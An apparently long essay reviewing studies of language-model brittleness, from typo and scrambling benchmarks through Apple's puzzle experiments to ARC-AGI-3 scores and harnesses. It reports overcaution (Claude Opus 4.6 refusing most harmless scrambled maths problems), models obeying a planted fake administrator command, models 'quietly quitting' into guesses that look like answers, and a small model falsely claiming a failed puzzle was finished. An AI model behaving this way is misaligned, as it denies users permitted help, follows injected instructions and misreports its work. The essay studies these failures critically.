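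The table shows drops in percentage points, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Model | Typos, spacing and other changes to words | Stray characters around the prompt | Added persona, emotion or explanation | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

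Each figure is the drop from the most harmful change of its type, so it overstates the typical drop, just as publishing the best of several scores overstates typical performance. Across the three most harmful changes to words, Claude Opus 4.5 lost an average of 2.8 points, or 2.4 when it reasoned step by step first. That is a small loss for questions full of typos, though it is odd that reasoning reduced it so little.

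The test settings also put the models at a disadvantage. In the main tests, they had to reply with the letter of an answer, and GPT-5 ran with almost no reasoning, so its results don't show the best it could do. Romanou and colleagues ran each test only once, so some answers may have changed through ordinary inconsistency. The small effect of paraphrasing may be an underestimate, because GPT-4o may have rewritten awkward questions into the standard prose that language models handle best.

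A single change altered the order of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. This is a reason not to rely on small leads, but it doesn't necessarily mean that scores changed much, because a few different answers can swap two models that are nearly level.

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) found much less sensitivity to typos than *Brittlebench* did. The study applied seven kinds of change, each at five levels of severity, to the 100 problems behind GSM-Symbolic. OpenAI's small reasoning model o4-mini got 98% of the unaltered problems right. It scored 98.9% with typos and 96.5% with paraphrases, in a weighted average that counts the most heavily altered questions most. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, which is small enough to run on a personal computer, fell from 72% to 47% with typos. Irrelevant sentences seriously harmed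 only one of the four models, GPT-4o mini. The contrast with *Brittlebench* probably comes from the tasks as much as from the models. A school problem about apples still makes sense with half its words misspelt, but a typo in a multiple-choice question may obscure a technical term needed to answer it.

### Scrambled text and refusals

Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, made much more drastic changes to the 2024 and 2025 AIME competition problems. They used 13 transformations that a program can reverse exactly, and told the models how to undo nearly all of them. The mildest inserted "not not" before numbers and adjectives, or defined "most" to mean "least". Others reversed the word order, interleaved two problems letter by letter, or wrote the text in a grid to be read up and down the columns. The numbers and the mathematics stay the same, so the sums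 don't get harder.

Accuracy dropped by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and by as much as 54% for open-weight models. Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy dropped by 52%, which at first sight puts it with the weakest open-weight models.

Most of the marks Claude lost were for refusals. It declined the great majority of the questions with rearranged symbols, and Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety training led it to treat them as attempts to smuggle in forbidden instructions. Refusing a harmless mathematics problem is a real fault, since it helps the user no more than a wrong answer would, but it isn't evidence of weak reasoning. Suppose a model refuses 50 of 100 questions and gets 45 of the rest right. Its score is 45% if refusals count as errors and 90% if they are excluded. A fair report gives both figures, because the refused questions may have been the hardest.

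The open-weight models' losses need a different correction. To solve a scrambled problem, a model must first recover the text. A model that places each character correctly 99.9% of the time will recover a 400-character problem perfectly only 67% of the time. Some slips are harmless, but a wrong digit ruins the answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results on the 2024 problems show how much this step matters. It scored 99% when the text snaked back and forth along the rows of a grid and 65% when it snaked up and down the columns. The problems were identical, so the layout must account for the 34-point difference. Qwen3 30B fell from 16% to about 1%.

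Tokens usually cover several letters, and a column of text breaks them up, so the failures on letter-by-letter scrambling may have more to do with how models process text than with how they do mathematics. One could separate the two by asking each model only to write out the original problem, then comparing its mathematics on the problems it recovered correctly. All the models did fairly well on the transformations that left words whole and changed only their meaning, which are the closest to ordinary rewording.

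A limit on answer length also accounts for some of the failures. Golikov and colleagues stopped each answer at 32,000 tokens and counted unfinished ones as wrong. On one grid, Nvidia's Nemotron 7B averaged 27,000 tokens per answer and got nothing right, so it must often have reached the limit. A higher limit might have helped, though the researchers describe its working as going in circles. The limit is less likely to explain Qwen3's 1% on the column layout, because its answers there averaged only 13,000 tokens.

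### Conflicting instructions and impossible questions

Only two of the seven kinds of change in Golsefid's study seriously hurt all four models. One of them left the problem unchanged but added an instruction to the prompt that contradicted it. The instruction ranged from a suggestion at the mildest level to a fake command from a system administrator at the most severe. Golsefid counted a model as having collapsed when its accuracy fell below 80% of its score on the unaltered problems. All four models collapsed at some level, but o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so only at the most severe.

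This may not be a failure of reasoning. A model that drops the problem because of an instruction in the prompt may still be able to solve it, and its mistake may be following an instruction it should have ignored. In practice, that mistake can matter more than an arithmetic error, for example when a model reads a web page where a stranger has planted instructions.

In the last group, Golsefid made the questions impossible to answer, so the right response was to point this out. Success depended heavily on why a question couldn't be answered.

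| Why the question has no answer | Share of responses that recognised it |
|---|---|
| Essential information is missing | 92–95% |
| The question cites made-up evidence | 78–90% |
| Nobody can know the answer yet | 36–74% |
| The question is about something that doesn't exist | 33–67% |
| The premise is impossible | 7–8% for three models, 47% for Phi-4-mini |

A baker who makes 9 rolls and sells 12 of them is an invented example of an impossible premise. Most models did the sum anyway. The prompt may have encouraged this by asking for a final number in a set format. But the models received the same prompt when information was missing and nearly always objected then, so the format can't be the whole explanation. The weakest model did best, which is also strange. GPT-4o mini marked the responses to these questions without a human check, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain until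 someone repeats the test with human markers.

Strictly speaking, neither group tests brittleness, because the changes also require the model to decide which instruction counts or notice that a question is faulty. Both groups are still worth including in a test, since ordinary benchmarks contain only questions that have answers.

### Which weaknesses remain at the frontier

Headlines about brittleness often leave out which models the researchers tested. In *Large Language Models Badly Generalize across Option Length, Problem Types*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) report that changing only the length of the answer options moved the MMLU score of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a very small model, from 60 up to 89 or down to 36. They also found that GPT-4o, from 2024, lost 25 points when they changed the type of question, which may have changed the difficulty too. These are fair results about those models,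 but the title refers to language models in general.

The newest models in these studies are GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, all released by April 2026. Rewording a question or adding a plainly irrelevant detail seems to reduce the accuracy of models of that generation very little, at least in mathematics. Changing the numbers in a question is probably not a serious problem for them either. The drop in accuracy from this was already negligible for GPT-4o in 2024, although the main renumbering study of 2026 included no leading commercial model.

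Typos still lower scores by a few points when a model answers without much reasoning, and unusual layouts can lower them far more, even for a model as strong as Gemini 3.1 Pro. Needless refusals were a large problem for Claude Opus 4.6. How frontier models handle conflicting instructions and impossible premises remains an open question, because Golsefid tested only small or older models.

The improvement counts against the pattern-matching view. It doesn't show whether the coverage view or the test-flaw view is right, because the GSM-Symbolic templates are public and any developer can use them to generate thousands of practice problems.

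## Lengthening the problems and controlling the training data

Companies keep the training data of commercial models secret, so some researchers train small models from scratch on data they generate themselves. They then know every training example and can state exactly how a test problem differs from all of them. The drawback is that these models are tiny compared with commercial ones and are trained on nothing but the exercise.

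Such experiments are also useful for studying length, where what matters is whether the score falls further than the extra steps can explain.

### A letter-shifting exercise

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) built an exercise from the 26 letters and two operations. F1 moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, and F2 moves the first letter of a string to the end. The model receives a short string and the operations to apply, and writes the intermediate string before its answer. For example, applying F1 and then F2 to APPLE gives NCCYR and then CCYRN.

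The researchers trained models with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters from scratch and fine-tuned two open-weight models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B, on the same exercise. The last column of the table gives the share of responses that were entirely correct.

| What changed | Model | Training exercises | Test exercises | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | From scratch | Same kind as the test | Same kind as training | 100% |
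| Combination | From scratch | F1 F1, F1 F2 and F2 F1 | F2 F2 | 0.01% |
| Operation | From scratch | F1 F1 | F1 F2 | 0% |
| Length of string | From scratch | Four letters | Two, three, five or six letters | 0% |
| Number of steps | Qwen3 14B | Two | Three | 0.26% |
| Number of steps | Qwen3 14B | Two | One | 0% |
| Format | Qwen3 14B | Clean prompts | Prompts with 5% noise | 10% |

The models' wrong answers resembled their training data. One model had trained only on F1 followed by F2. Asked to apply F1 twice to HUSP, it correctly wrote UHFC, but then applied F2 instead of F1 and answered HFCU. The correct answer was HUSP. Another model, trained on four-letter strings, gave a four-letter answer to a five-letter problem.

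Some right answers were also poor evidence of reasoning. F1 and F2 give the same result in either order, so models trained on one order got every answer right on the other, but they wrote the wrong intermediate string every time. Zhao and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning is a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution.

Several of the zeros are weaker evidence of brittleness than they seem. A model trained only on F1 has no way to learn what the label F2 means, and neither would a person. The new combination is a fairer test because the training data included F2 as a first step and as a second step, just never twice in a row. The model still failed almost every time, which does show brittleness.

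Zhao and colleagues support their conclusion with a theorem, which puts a ceiling on the average error in the test:

test error ≤ training error + 2*B*Δ + a term that shrinks as the training set grows

Here *B* is the largest possible error on one example, and Δ measures how much the training and test distributions differ, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. Once Δ reaches 0.5, the theorem's upper bound on the error is at least *B*, which the error can't exceed anyway. With entirely new combinations Δ is 1, so the collapse is consistent with the theorem but doesn't follow from it.

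When the researchers mixed in examples of an unseen combination, at only about 15 per 100,000, the model quickly learned to solve it. They call this a patch that slightly enlarges what the model has seen. That seems too dismissive, because a few examples can't cover all 456,976 possible four-letter strings. The model must have applied what it learned to strings that weren't among the new examples. It generalized less well to unfamiliar arrangements of letters, where new examples helped only with very similar strings.

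### Shortest routes on new maps

In *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, Tong, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on a more varied task and got a more encouraging result. The task was to find a shortest route between two points on a grid map with some roads blocked. The model first trained on random walks across all the maps, which taught it which points are neighbours. It then trained on shortest routes on one map, and the researchers tested it on three others. It had to give the whole route at once, as a list of compass directions, without any working.

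On the other maps, the model found a shortest route over 90% of the time, provided the route was no longer than those it had practised. It had already seen random walks on these maps, but those walks were much longer than the test routes and weren't aimed at any destination, so they couldn't have taught it which routes were shortest. It must have carried that skill over from the practice map, which is hard to reconcile with a strict version of the pattern-matching view.

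Because Tong and colleagues controlled every stage of training, they could measure what each contributed:

- **Coverage of the data** mattered most. For the same number of training routes, one route for each of many pairs of points gave 94% success on the new maps, while 32 routes for each of fewer pairs gave 82%. Past a certain point, adding more pairs made almost no difference.
- **Reinforcement learning** made training more stable, but never beat the best model trained on worked examples.
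- **Extra computation at answer time** improved scores for both kinds of model, but didn't rescue them on longer routes.

The model failed on longer routes, even on the map it was trained on. Adding slightly longer routes to the training data helped.

### How quickly small errors add up

Failures on long problems may come only from small errors adding up, as in the thirty-day bakery problem. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, a chain of *L* steps succeeds with probability *p*^*L*. At *p* = 0.9999, a chain of 1,023 steps succeeds 90% of the time, and one of 32,767 steps about 4% of the time. If *p* drops to 0.999, the shorter chain succeeds only 36% of the time. A model can therefore appear to reach a limit on the length of problem it can solve, even though its accuracy at each step stays the same.

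Tong and colleagues tested this explanation by cutting each long route into halves short enough to resemble the training routes and asking for each half separately.

| Length of route | Both halves right | Whole route right | Whole route right, when both halves were |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21–30 moves | 84.6% | 77.4% | 81.1% |
| 31–40 moves | 79.6% | 53.0% | 58.9% |

If errors in the halves were the only cause of failure, the model would solve the full route about as often as it solved both halves. On the longest routes, its success rate was 27 points lower than that. Tong and colleagues call this extra loss "recursive instability". It is good evidence that length can cause failures beyond those expected from errors in the halves, at least in a model that can't write down intermediate steps.

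The same comparison would be useful for larger models. A tester who knows how often a model solves the short pieces can calculate how often it should solve the long problem. Only a success rate below that figure needs another explanation.

The formula also assumes that nobody ever corrects a mistake. Suppose a check after each step catches and repairs a share *c* of the errors. The chance of success becomes

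(1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*))^*L*

With *p* = 0.9999 and 32,767 steps, a check that catches 90% of errors raises the success rate from 4% to 72%, and one that catches 99% raises it to 97%. A model that is good at noticing mistakes can therefore complete a very long task without being nearly perfect at each step. However, a model checking its own work may repeat the misunderstanding that caused the error, a problem that a compiler or a program enforcing the rules of a game doesn't have.

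Small models often don't recover from a mistake. *BeyondBench* (2025) includes a transcript of Qwen3-4B attempting the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks, with seven disks. The solution takes 127 moves. At move 23 the model put a large disk on a smaller one, which is illegal. It made invalid moves for another 40 steps, then wrote that it had finished.

Larger models recover better from errors. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the beginning of a solution to a school mathematics problem and asked them to finish it. Each solution contained a planted arithmetic error, such as 9 × 4 = 15. The smallest models lost 50–60% of their accuracy, and the loss shrank steeply with size. The problems were short, and a crude planted error may be easier for a model to spot than its own, so the result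 doesn't give a value of *c* for a task with thousands of steps.

### Apple's puzzles

The most famous test of length is *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which prompted Marcus's claim of a "knockout blow". It gave reasoning models four puzzles that could be made larger without changing the rules.

| Puzzle | Task | Length of the shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
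| Tower of Hanoi | Move *n* disks from one peg to another, one at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one | 2^*n* − 1 moves |
| Checker jumping | Swap *n* red and *n* blue checkers on a line with one empty space | (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves |
| River crossing | Ferry *n* actors and their *n* agents across, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there | 11 moves for three pairs |
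| Blocks world | Rearrange *n* blocks from two stacks into one | Roughly proportional to *n* |

The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, and had no tools. They attempted each size of puzzle 25 times, and a simulator checked every move. Ordinary models did about as well as reasoning models, or better, on small puzzles, but reasoning models did better on medium-sized ones. Beyond a certain size, which differed by model and puzzle, both kinds scored close to zero.

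Two other findings were stranger. As the puzzles approached the size at which a model's accuracy collapsed, the model wrote less reasoning, even though it was mostly far below its 64,000-token limit. When Shojaee and colleagues put the complete method for the Tower of Hanoi or checker jumping in the prompt, so that the model only had to carry it out, accuracy still collapsed at roughly the same size.

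Length alone can't explain the results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the five-disk tower, which takes 31 moves, but failed the river crossing with three pairs, which takes 11, typically going wrong around the fourth move. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger river crossings are rare on the web, so models saw few of them in training. That explanation fits the coverage view, but nobody outside the companies could check it.

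The simple formula doesn't fit either. On the eight-disk tower, which takes 255 moves, the first mistake typically came around move 40 or 50. If models made one error every 40 to 50 moves whatever the puzzle's size, they would finish the five-disk tower only about half the time, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did far better. The error rate per move must have risen as the puzzle grew, much as it did on Tong's longer routes.

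### Which of the replies hold up?

Within days, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) argued that the collapse came from the design of the test. Lawsen ran the experiments, and Anthropic's Claude Opus did most of the writing.

The strongest objection was that the river-crossing puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people, yet Apple's team had marked models wrong for not solving it. They have since restricted the puzzle to fewer than six pairs. They point out that the models they tested were already failing with three pairs, which is solvable, so the collapse remains after the invalid results are removed.

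Lawsen also argued that models reached the token limit or cut their answers short to stay under it. One had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens is enough for 12 disks but not for 13. This is a good objection to testing the largest towers, and Apple's team has dropped those above 12 disks. It doesn't explain failures at eight disks, where a full answer takes about 2,500 tokens. Lawsen acknowledged that the collapse came well before the limit and suggested that models stopped too soon. But stopping early wouldn't explain why these models were making illegal moves a fifth of the way through the list.

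Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, checked both objections with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Apple's team hadn't tested. They asked it for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, each time from the position it had reached, so that no answer was long. The model still failed at around eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse. They struggled from four disks, and often made legal moves back and forth indefinitely.

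The same model did very well on river crossings that have a solution. It reliably solved a version with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which takes about 200 moves. That version is long but easy, because two pairs can cross together and one pair can return for the next, so nobody is ever separated from their agent. The hardest versions had only four or five pairs, but their boat held three people, too few for two pairs to cross together. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of difficulty, as Lawsen had argued. Gemini 2.5 Pro also had little trouble with the small puzzles that use a two-person boat, so Apple's results on three pairs don't apply to every reasoning model of 2025.

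Lawsen's best-known experiment asked models for a program instead of a list of moves. Several wrote a short program, in under 5,000 tokens, that solved the 15-disk tower. Lawsen ran too few trials to give reliable success rates. The result is believable because the method is in many textbooks, but for the same reason it shows only that the models could state the method, not that they could have worked it out. Lawsen was right that Apple's test didn't show models failing to understand the puzzle, and Apple's team was right that the models couldn't reliably carry out by hand a method they had been given.

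Whether that matters depends on the claim. Someone who wants the puzzle solved should let the model write the program. Apple's team replied that a teacher who asks a student to solve an integral by hand already has the answer and wants to know whether the student can do it. That is a fair reason to ban tools in a test of reasoning, but the conclusion should then be limited to reasoning without tools.

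There seem to be no published results for 2026 models on these four puzzles, so we don't know whether eight disks is a limit for current AI. The nearest recent evidence comes from mazes. *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026) reports that three models that accept images solved 6 of 150 episodes, and attributes the failures partly to the number of steps. But the models also had to read the maze from a picture and discover how its switches and gates worked. The researchers propose a text version to find out how much of the failure came from misreading the picture.

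### Less effort on harder problems

Apple found that models reasoned less on the hardest puzzles, and *RELIC*, by Petty, Hu and colleagues, found the same pattern in a very different task. Models were given an invented grammar and a string of symbols, and asked whether the grammar could produce the string. In a miniature example, a string consists of A then B, A consists of C then D, and B consists of E then F. If C, D, E and F stand for the symbols t43, t51, t66 and t72, the grammar can produce only the string "t43 t51 t66 t72". If the first two symbols are swapped, the correct answer is no.

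A program can generate endless new grammars, so memorised answers don't help. The full test used 200 grammars with up to 500 rules of each kind, and strings of up to 50 symbols. OpenAI's o3 scored highest of the eight models, at 70.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. All the models did worse as the grammars and strings grew, and were at or near chance on the largest grammars.

With the standard method, the work grows with the cube of the string's length, so doubling the length takes eight times as much work. The models' reasoning instead peaked on short strings, at roughly 10% of the available tokens, and then shrank. GPT-5 sorted the visible working of OpenAI's three GPT-4.1 models into attempts to apply the rules and guesses based on clues such as the string's length. The switch to guessing came at about the same length as the drop in reasoning.

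Petty and colleagues call this "quiet quitting". They infer that o3 and o4-mini do it too, because their token counts follow the same curve, but those models' working is hidden. The models may quit because they can't keep the method going, or because training favoured short answers. Asking for a complete derivation every time would help to separate these explanations, though Apple's results when it supplied the method suggest that instructions alone may not be enough.

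The danger for users is that a guess can look like an ordinary answer. A developer can check for guessing by plotting the number of tokens a model uses against the size of the problem. If the known methods need more work on larger problems but the token count falls, the model has probably stopped using any of them.

*RELIC* appeared in a journal in July 2026, but the researchers tested OpenAI's models in April and May 2025. Its scores are therefore over a year older than its publication date, and they come from the same generation of models that Apple's study tested.

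### How far the small-model results carry over

An experiment on a small model can prove that a certain cause produces a certain failure, but not how often that cause operates in a model whose training data covers much of the internet. A model trained only on four-letter strings has seen no five-letter ones, whereas a frontier model has trained on problems of many lengths. Training on a range of lengths improved the performance of Zhao's models on other lengths, and training on slightly longer routes helped Tong's. If the same holds for larger models, broad training should make failures rarer and confine them to less familiar kinds of problem. This favours the coverage view but falls well short of proving it.

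Zhao and colleagues argue that their findings extend to large models, because the fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models failed in the same way. This is weak support. Fine-tuning a model only on two-step exercises can teach it to produce two steps whatever the question, and the prompts in their printed examples use the labels F1 and F2 without explaining them. The Llama and Qwen models are also far smaller than the leading commercial ones. A better test would explain both operations in plain English to a model that hadn't been fine-tuned on the exercises.

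The instability Tong found may carry over better to larger models, since they also made more errors per move as Apple's puzzles grew. But Tong's model had to produce the whole route at once, whereas a reasoning model can write down a halfway point and solve each half separately. A system that works on each subtask in isolation, like the recursive models that Yang and colleagues analysed, keeps every piece close to the length it was trained on.

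Tools reduce the effect of a model's errors even more. A model that writes a program for the 15-disk tower has to get perhaps a dozen lines right, and the computer then makes the 32,767 moves without error. A proof checker helps similarly in mathematics by rejecting bad steps before later steps depend on them. In both cases the model's error rate still matters, but a mistake usually means trying again rather than failing the whole task.

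Many long tasks offer no such protection. Nobody can write a short program for negotiating a contract, and a wrong assumption in the third week of a project may go unnoticed. Errors in these tasks can build up much as they do in the formula, and a success rate measured with a reliable checker will be too optimistic for them. A claim that a model can handle long tasks is much more informative if it includes what checked the intermediate steps and how often the model succeeded without that check.

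## Testing on tasks designed to be new: the ARC-AGI puzzles

Outsiders can't control what a frontier model trains on, but they can try to invent tasks that no training set contains. The best-known attempt is ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019. Chollet argued that a test of intelligence should measure how efficiently a system learns new skills, rather than how skilled it already is. Skill at a known task can come from millions of practice examples or from clever programming, so a program can play chess better than any person and still be unable to learn draughts.

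The comparison is fair only if no test-taker has a head start, so the puzzles avoid words and cultural symbols. They rely on what the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) calls "Core Knowledge", such as knowing that objects persist and collide, or that shapes can be symmetrical. Chollet and Mike Knoop set up the foundation, usually called ARC Prize, as a nonprofit in 2024 to run the tests and award prizes.

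### How the first two versions fell

Each task in ARC-AGI-1 shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In an invented example, the first grid in each pair contains a red shape and a grey wall, and the second shows the shape pushed against the wall.

The winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private tasks by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did worse at first, with GPT-4o scoring 5% in 2024, according to Chollet, quoted in Willison (2024). That December, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. o3 had trained on the public practice tasks, but Chollet still called the result a "surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities".

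ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It kept the grids but required more steps of reasoning, so people took about 300 seconds per task instead of 30. The best entry in that year's contest scored 24%, according to ARC Prize. By March 2026, both versions were effectively saturated, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize in December 2026 with a score of 91.25% on hidden ARC-AGI-2 tasks.

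The foundation doesn't think all of this progress came from better reasoning. During its tests, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote "Target is Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its working. Those are the correct colour codes for ARC tasks, but the prompt contained only numbers, with no mention of ARC or colours. The model had evidently learned the code in training.

This is good evidence that Gemini 3 had seen ARC material, but much weaker evidence that seeing it raised the model's score. The colour code is public, so a model could learn it from other people's programs for solving the puzzles. The foundation worries more about practice on similar tasks. A developer can have a model invent and solve thousands of them, check the solutions automatically, and train on the reasoning that succeeded. The private tasks resembled the public ones closely enough for this to work. The foundation believes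 this happened, "either incidentally or intentionally", but has not shown how many points it added.

### The games of ARC-AGI-3

In the third version, released in March 2026, the foundation replaced the grid puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, they can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing happens between moves, so quick reactions don't help.

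Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The system prompt tells models only that they are playing a game, should try to win, and should reply with an action. A player has to experiment to find out what the controls do, guess what counts as winning, and apply what it learns to later levels. The first level is an easy introduction, and later levels combine mechanics from earlier ones.

The foundation hired game designers and tried to enforce novelty in several ways. Designers had to avoid resemblance to existing video games. They also compared the new games with each other. Two games probably had too much in common if a single program that could play both was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. Automated players then pressed keys at random, sometimes for a million moves. The foundation required that random play beat a level no more than once in 10,000 tries, except on introductory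 levels.

The program-length check shows only that the games differ from one another. The designers rely on their own judgement to decide whether the games also differ from everything a model has trained on. The exact rules of one public game, tu93, may be new, but it is a maze with guards and moving patrols, which many video games also have.

Twenty-five of the games are public. Another 55 are "semi-private". The foundation uses these to test commercial models, so it has to send them to the companies' servers, under agreements that the companies keep no data. The last 55 are for the foundation's competition, and very few people have access to them. The designers gave the private games different mechanics from the public ones so that practising on the public games would help less.

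### What "humans score 100%" means

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) summed up the results at launch as "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." These two figures measure different things. The 100% means that at least two of the roughly ten people who tried each game completed it. The AI figure is an efficiency score averaged over all the games.

The foundation recruited members of the public in San Francisco for 90-minute sessions. It paid them a fixed fee of over $100, plus $5 for each game they completed. They had one attempt at each game, with no instructions. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the 25 public games. Players completed every level in 145 of them (42%). All ten people who tried one game finished it, while only two of 14 finished another.

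A typical person therefore finishes fewer than half of these games. OpenAI later estimated from the foundation's records that the average tester would score 48% on the public games under the rules for AI. That is still far above the AI score of 0.26% at launch, but an AI that scores 60% may outperform most people.

### Scoring by squared action efficiency

The score depends on how many actions a player needs, as well as on whether it wins. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the model takes *a*, the model's score for the level is

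(*h*/*a*)²

up to a maximum of 115%. Suppose the baseline is 20 actions and the model takes 40. Its efficiency is 20/40, or a half, and its score is a quarter, or 25%. Without the square it would get 50%, which the foundation thought too generous to a player who blunders around. Testers stop a model once it has used five times the human number of actions, in this case 100, so the lowest score for completing a level is about 4%. Only moves in the game count. A model can reason for as long as it likes between them at no cost to its score.

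Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15. If the model takes twice the baseline on each of the first three levels and fails the fourth, its score for the game is 6/15 × 25%, or 10%. The total score is the average over all the games.

The formula makes low scores hard to interpret. A model that completed every level of every game but always took twice as many actions as the baseline would score 25%. A model could score 63% by completing every level with about 26% more actions than the baseline, or by matching people on most levels and failing the rest.

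At launch, the human baseline was the number of actions taken by the second-best person on each level, but the foundation found that luck affected this too much. On at least one level, an early choice that a player had no way to judge could make it impossible to finish in the fewest actions. By April 2026 the foundation had switched to the median among people who completed the level. For example, if the second-best person took 14 actions and the median person took 20, a model that took 40 would score 12% under the old rule and 25% under the new one.

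The foundation also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%. Under the old limit, someone who easily beat the baseline on every level but one would still have scored below 100%. Together the two changes added only about half a percentage point to scores, so they don't explain what happened next.

### From below 1% to 99.9% in six months

After the change in baseline, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score at launch, 0.5%. *Continual Harness* (Karten, 2026) reports that the best verified score at the end of June was 1.5%. The table shows how scores changed over the year, along with the harness and set of games used.

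| Date in 2026 | Model | Harness | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | Semi-private | 0.5% |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | Standard | Semi-private | 1.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | Semi-private | 7.8% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | Public | 13.3% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's, with two memory settings | Public | 38.3% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Schema, built for these games | Public | 95.4% |
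| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | Semi-private | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider adapter | Semi-private | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard | Not stated | 70.3% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Provider adapter | Not stated | 100% |

The memory settings come from OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Zeng, Wang and colleagues built the Schema harness and tested it themselves in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (2026). The September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and ARC Prize ran both of those tests itself.

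*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the results that the foundation announced on December 4. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led under the standard harness with 81.2%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% under that harness and 97.5% with a provider adapter. Tufa Labs won the separate competition for open-source systems that run offline, with 72.56%. The $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3 remains unclaimed.

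When GPT-6 Astra came out, the most widely shared comparison was between its score of 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Astra's score came from the provider adapter and Sol's from the standard harness, so the two results differ in both model and harness. With the standard harness for both, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%.

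That is still 55 of the 92 points, so Constantin's title overstates the case. Nobody can divide the credit exactly, because Sol has no published score on the semi-private games with the adapter. If that score were similar to Sol's 38.3% on the public games, the new model would account for around 60 points on that comparison too. The other scores from that summer also suggest that models really improved. Noqta's *ARC-AGI-3 2026* (2026), a company blog post, mentions a score of 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 in July, about twenty times its predecessor's.

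### What the adapter keeps between moves

In July, OpenAI found that the standard harness threw away a model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and the brief notes it had written beside them, but not the plans or theories behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every turn.

The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Each picture of the game has 4,096 cells, so the conversation could hold at most about 40 pictures. Because some levels take people around 50 actions, a model could lose the start of a level before it reached the end.

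OpenAI changed two settings. One kept the model's private reasoning from move to move. The other, called compaction, had the model summarize the older part of a long conversation instead of losing it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced one-sixth as much text. It also completed all six levels of a game in which no frontier model had got past the first.

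The provider adapter in ARC Prize's September tests does the same two things and contains no hints about the games. It preserves the model's private reasoning in a form that outsiders can't read, so ARC Prize can't inspect what information the adapter retains.

### Does the harness supply the intelligence?

The foundation had good reason to insist on a minimal harness, the software around a model. A programmer who has studied the games can build a strategy into the harness, and the score then measures the programmer's skill rather than the model's. To show this, the foundation released a harness that scores 100% on all the public games by replaying human moves. Under its March policy, the official leaderboard would use no special harness, because a truly general system should not need "task-specific external handholding".

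Its main evidence came from a harness that researchers at Duke University built for Claude Opus 4.6. On a version of the game tr87, the model scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it, but on another game, bp35, it scored 0% either way. The foundation took this as "clear evidence" that such gains don't carry over to games the builders hadn't seen.

The example doesn't establish that. The foundation says the researchers worked from three other games and had no access to the rest, so tr87 was apparently new to them as well. The games also differ in difficulty. Six of 12 people completed tr87, and two of 14 completed bp35. The Duke harness also let the model search its whole move history with code, so part of the gain may have come from better memory rather than from a strategy.

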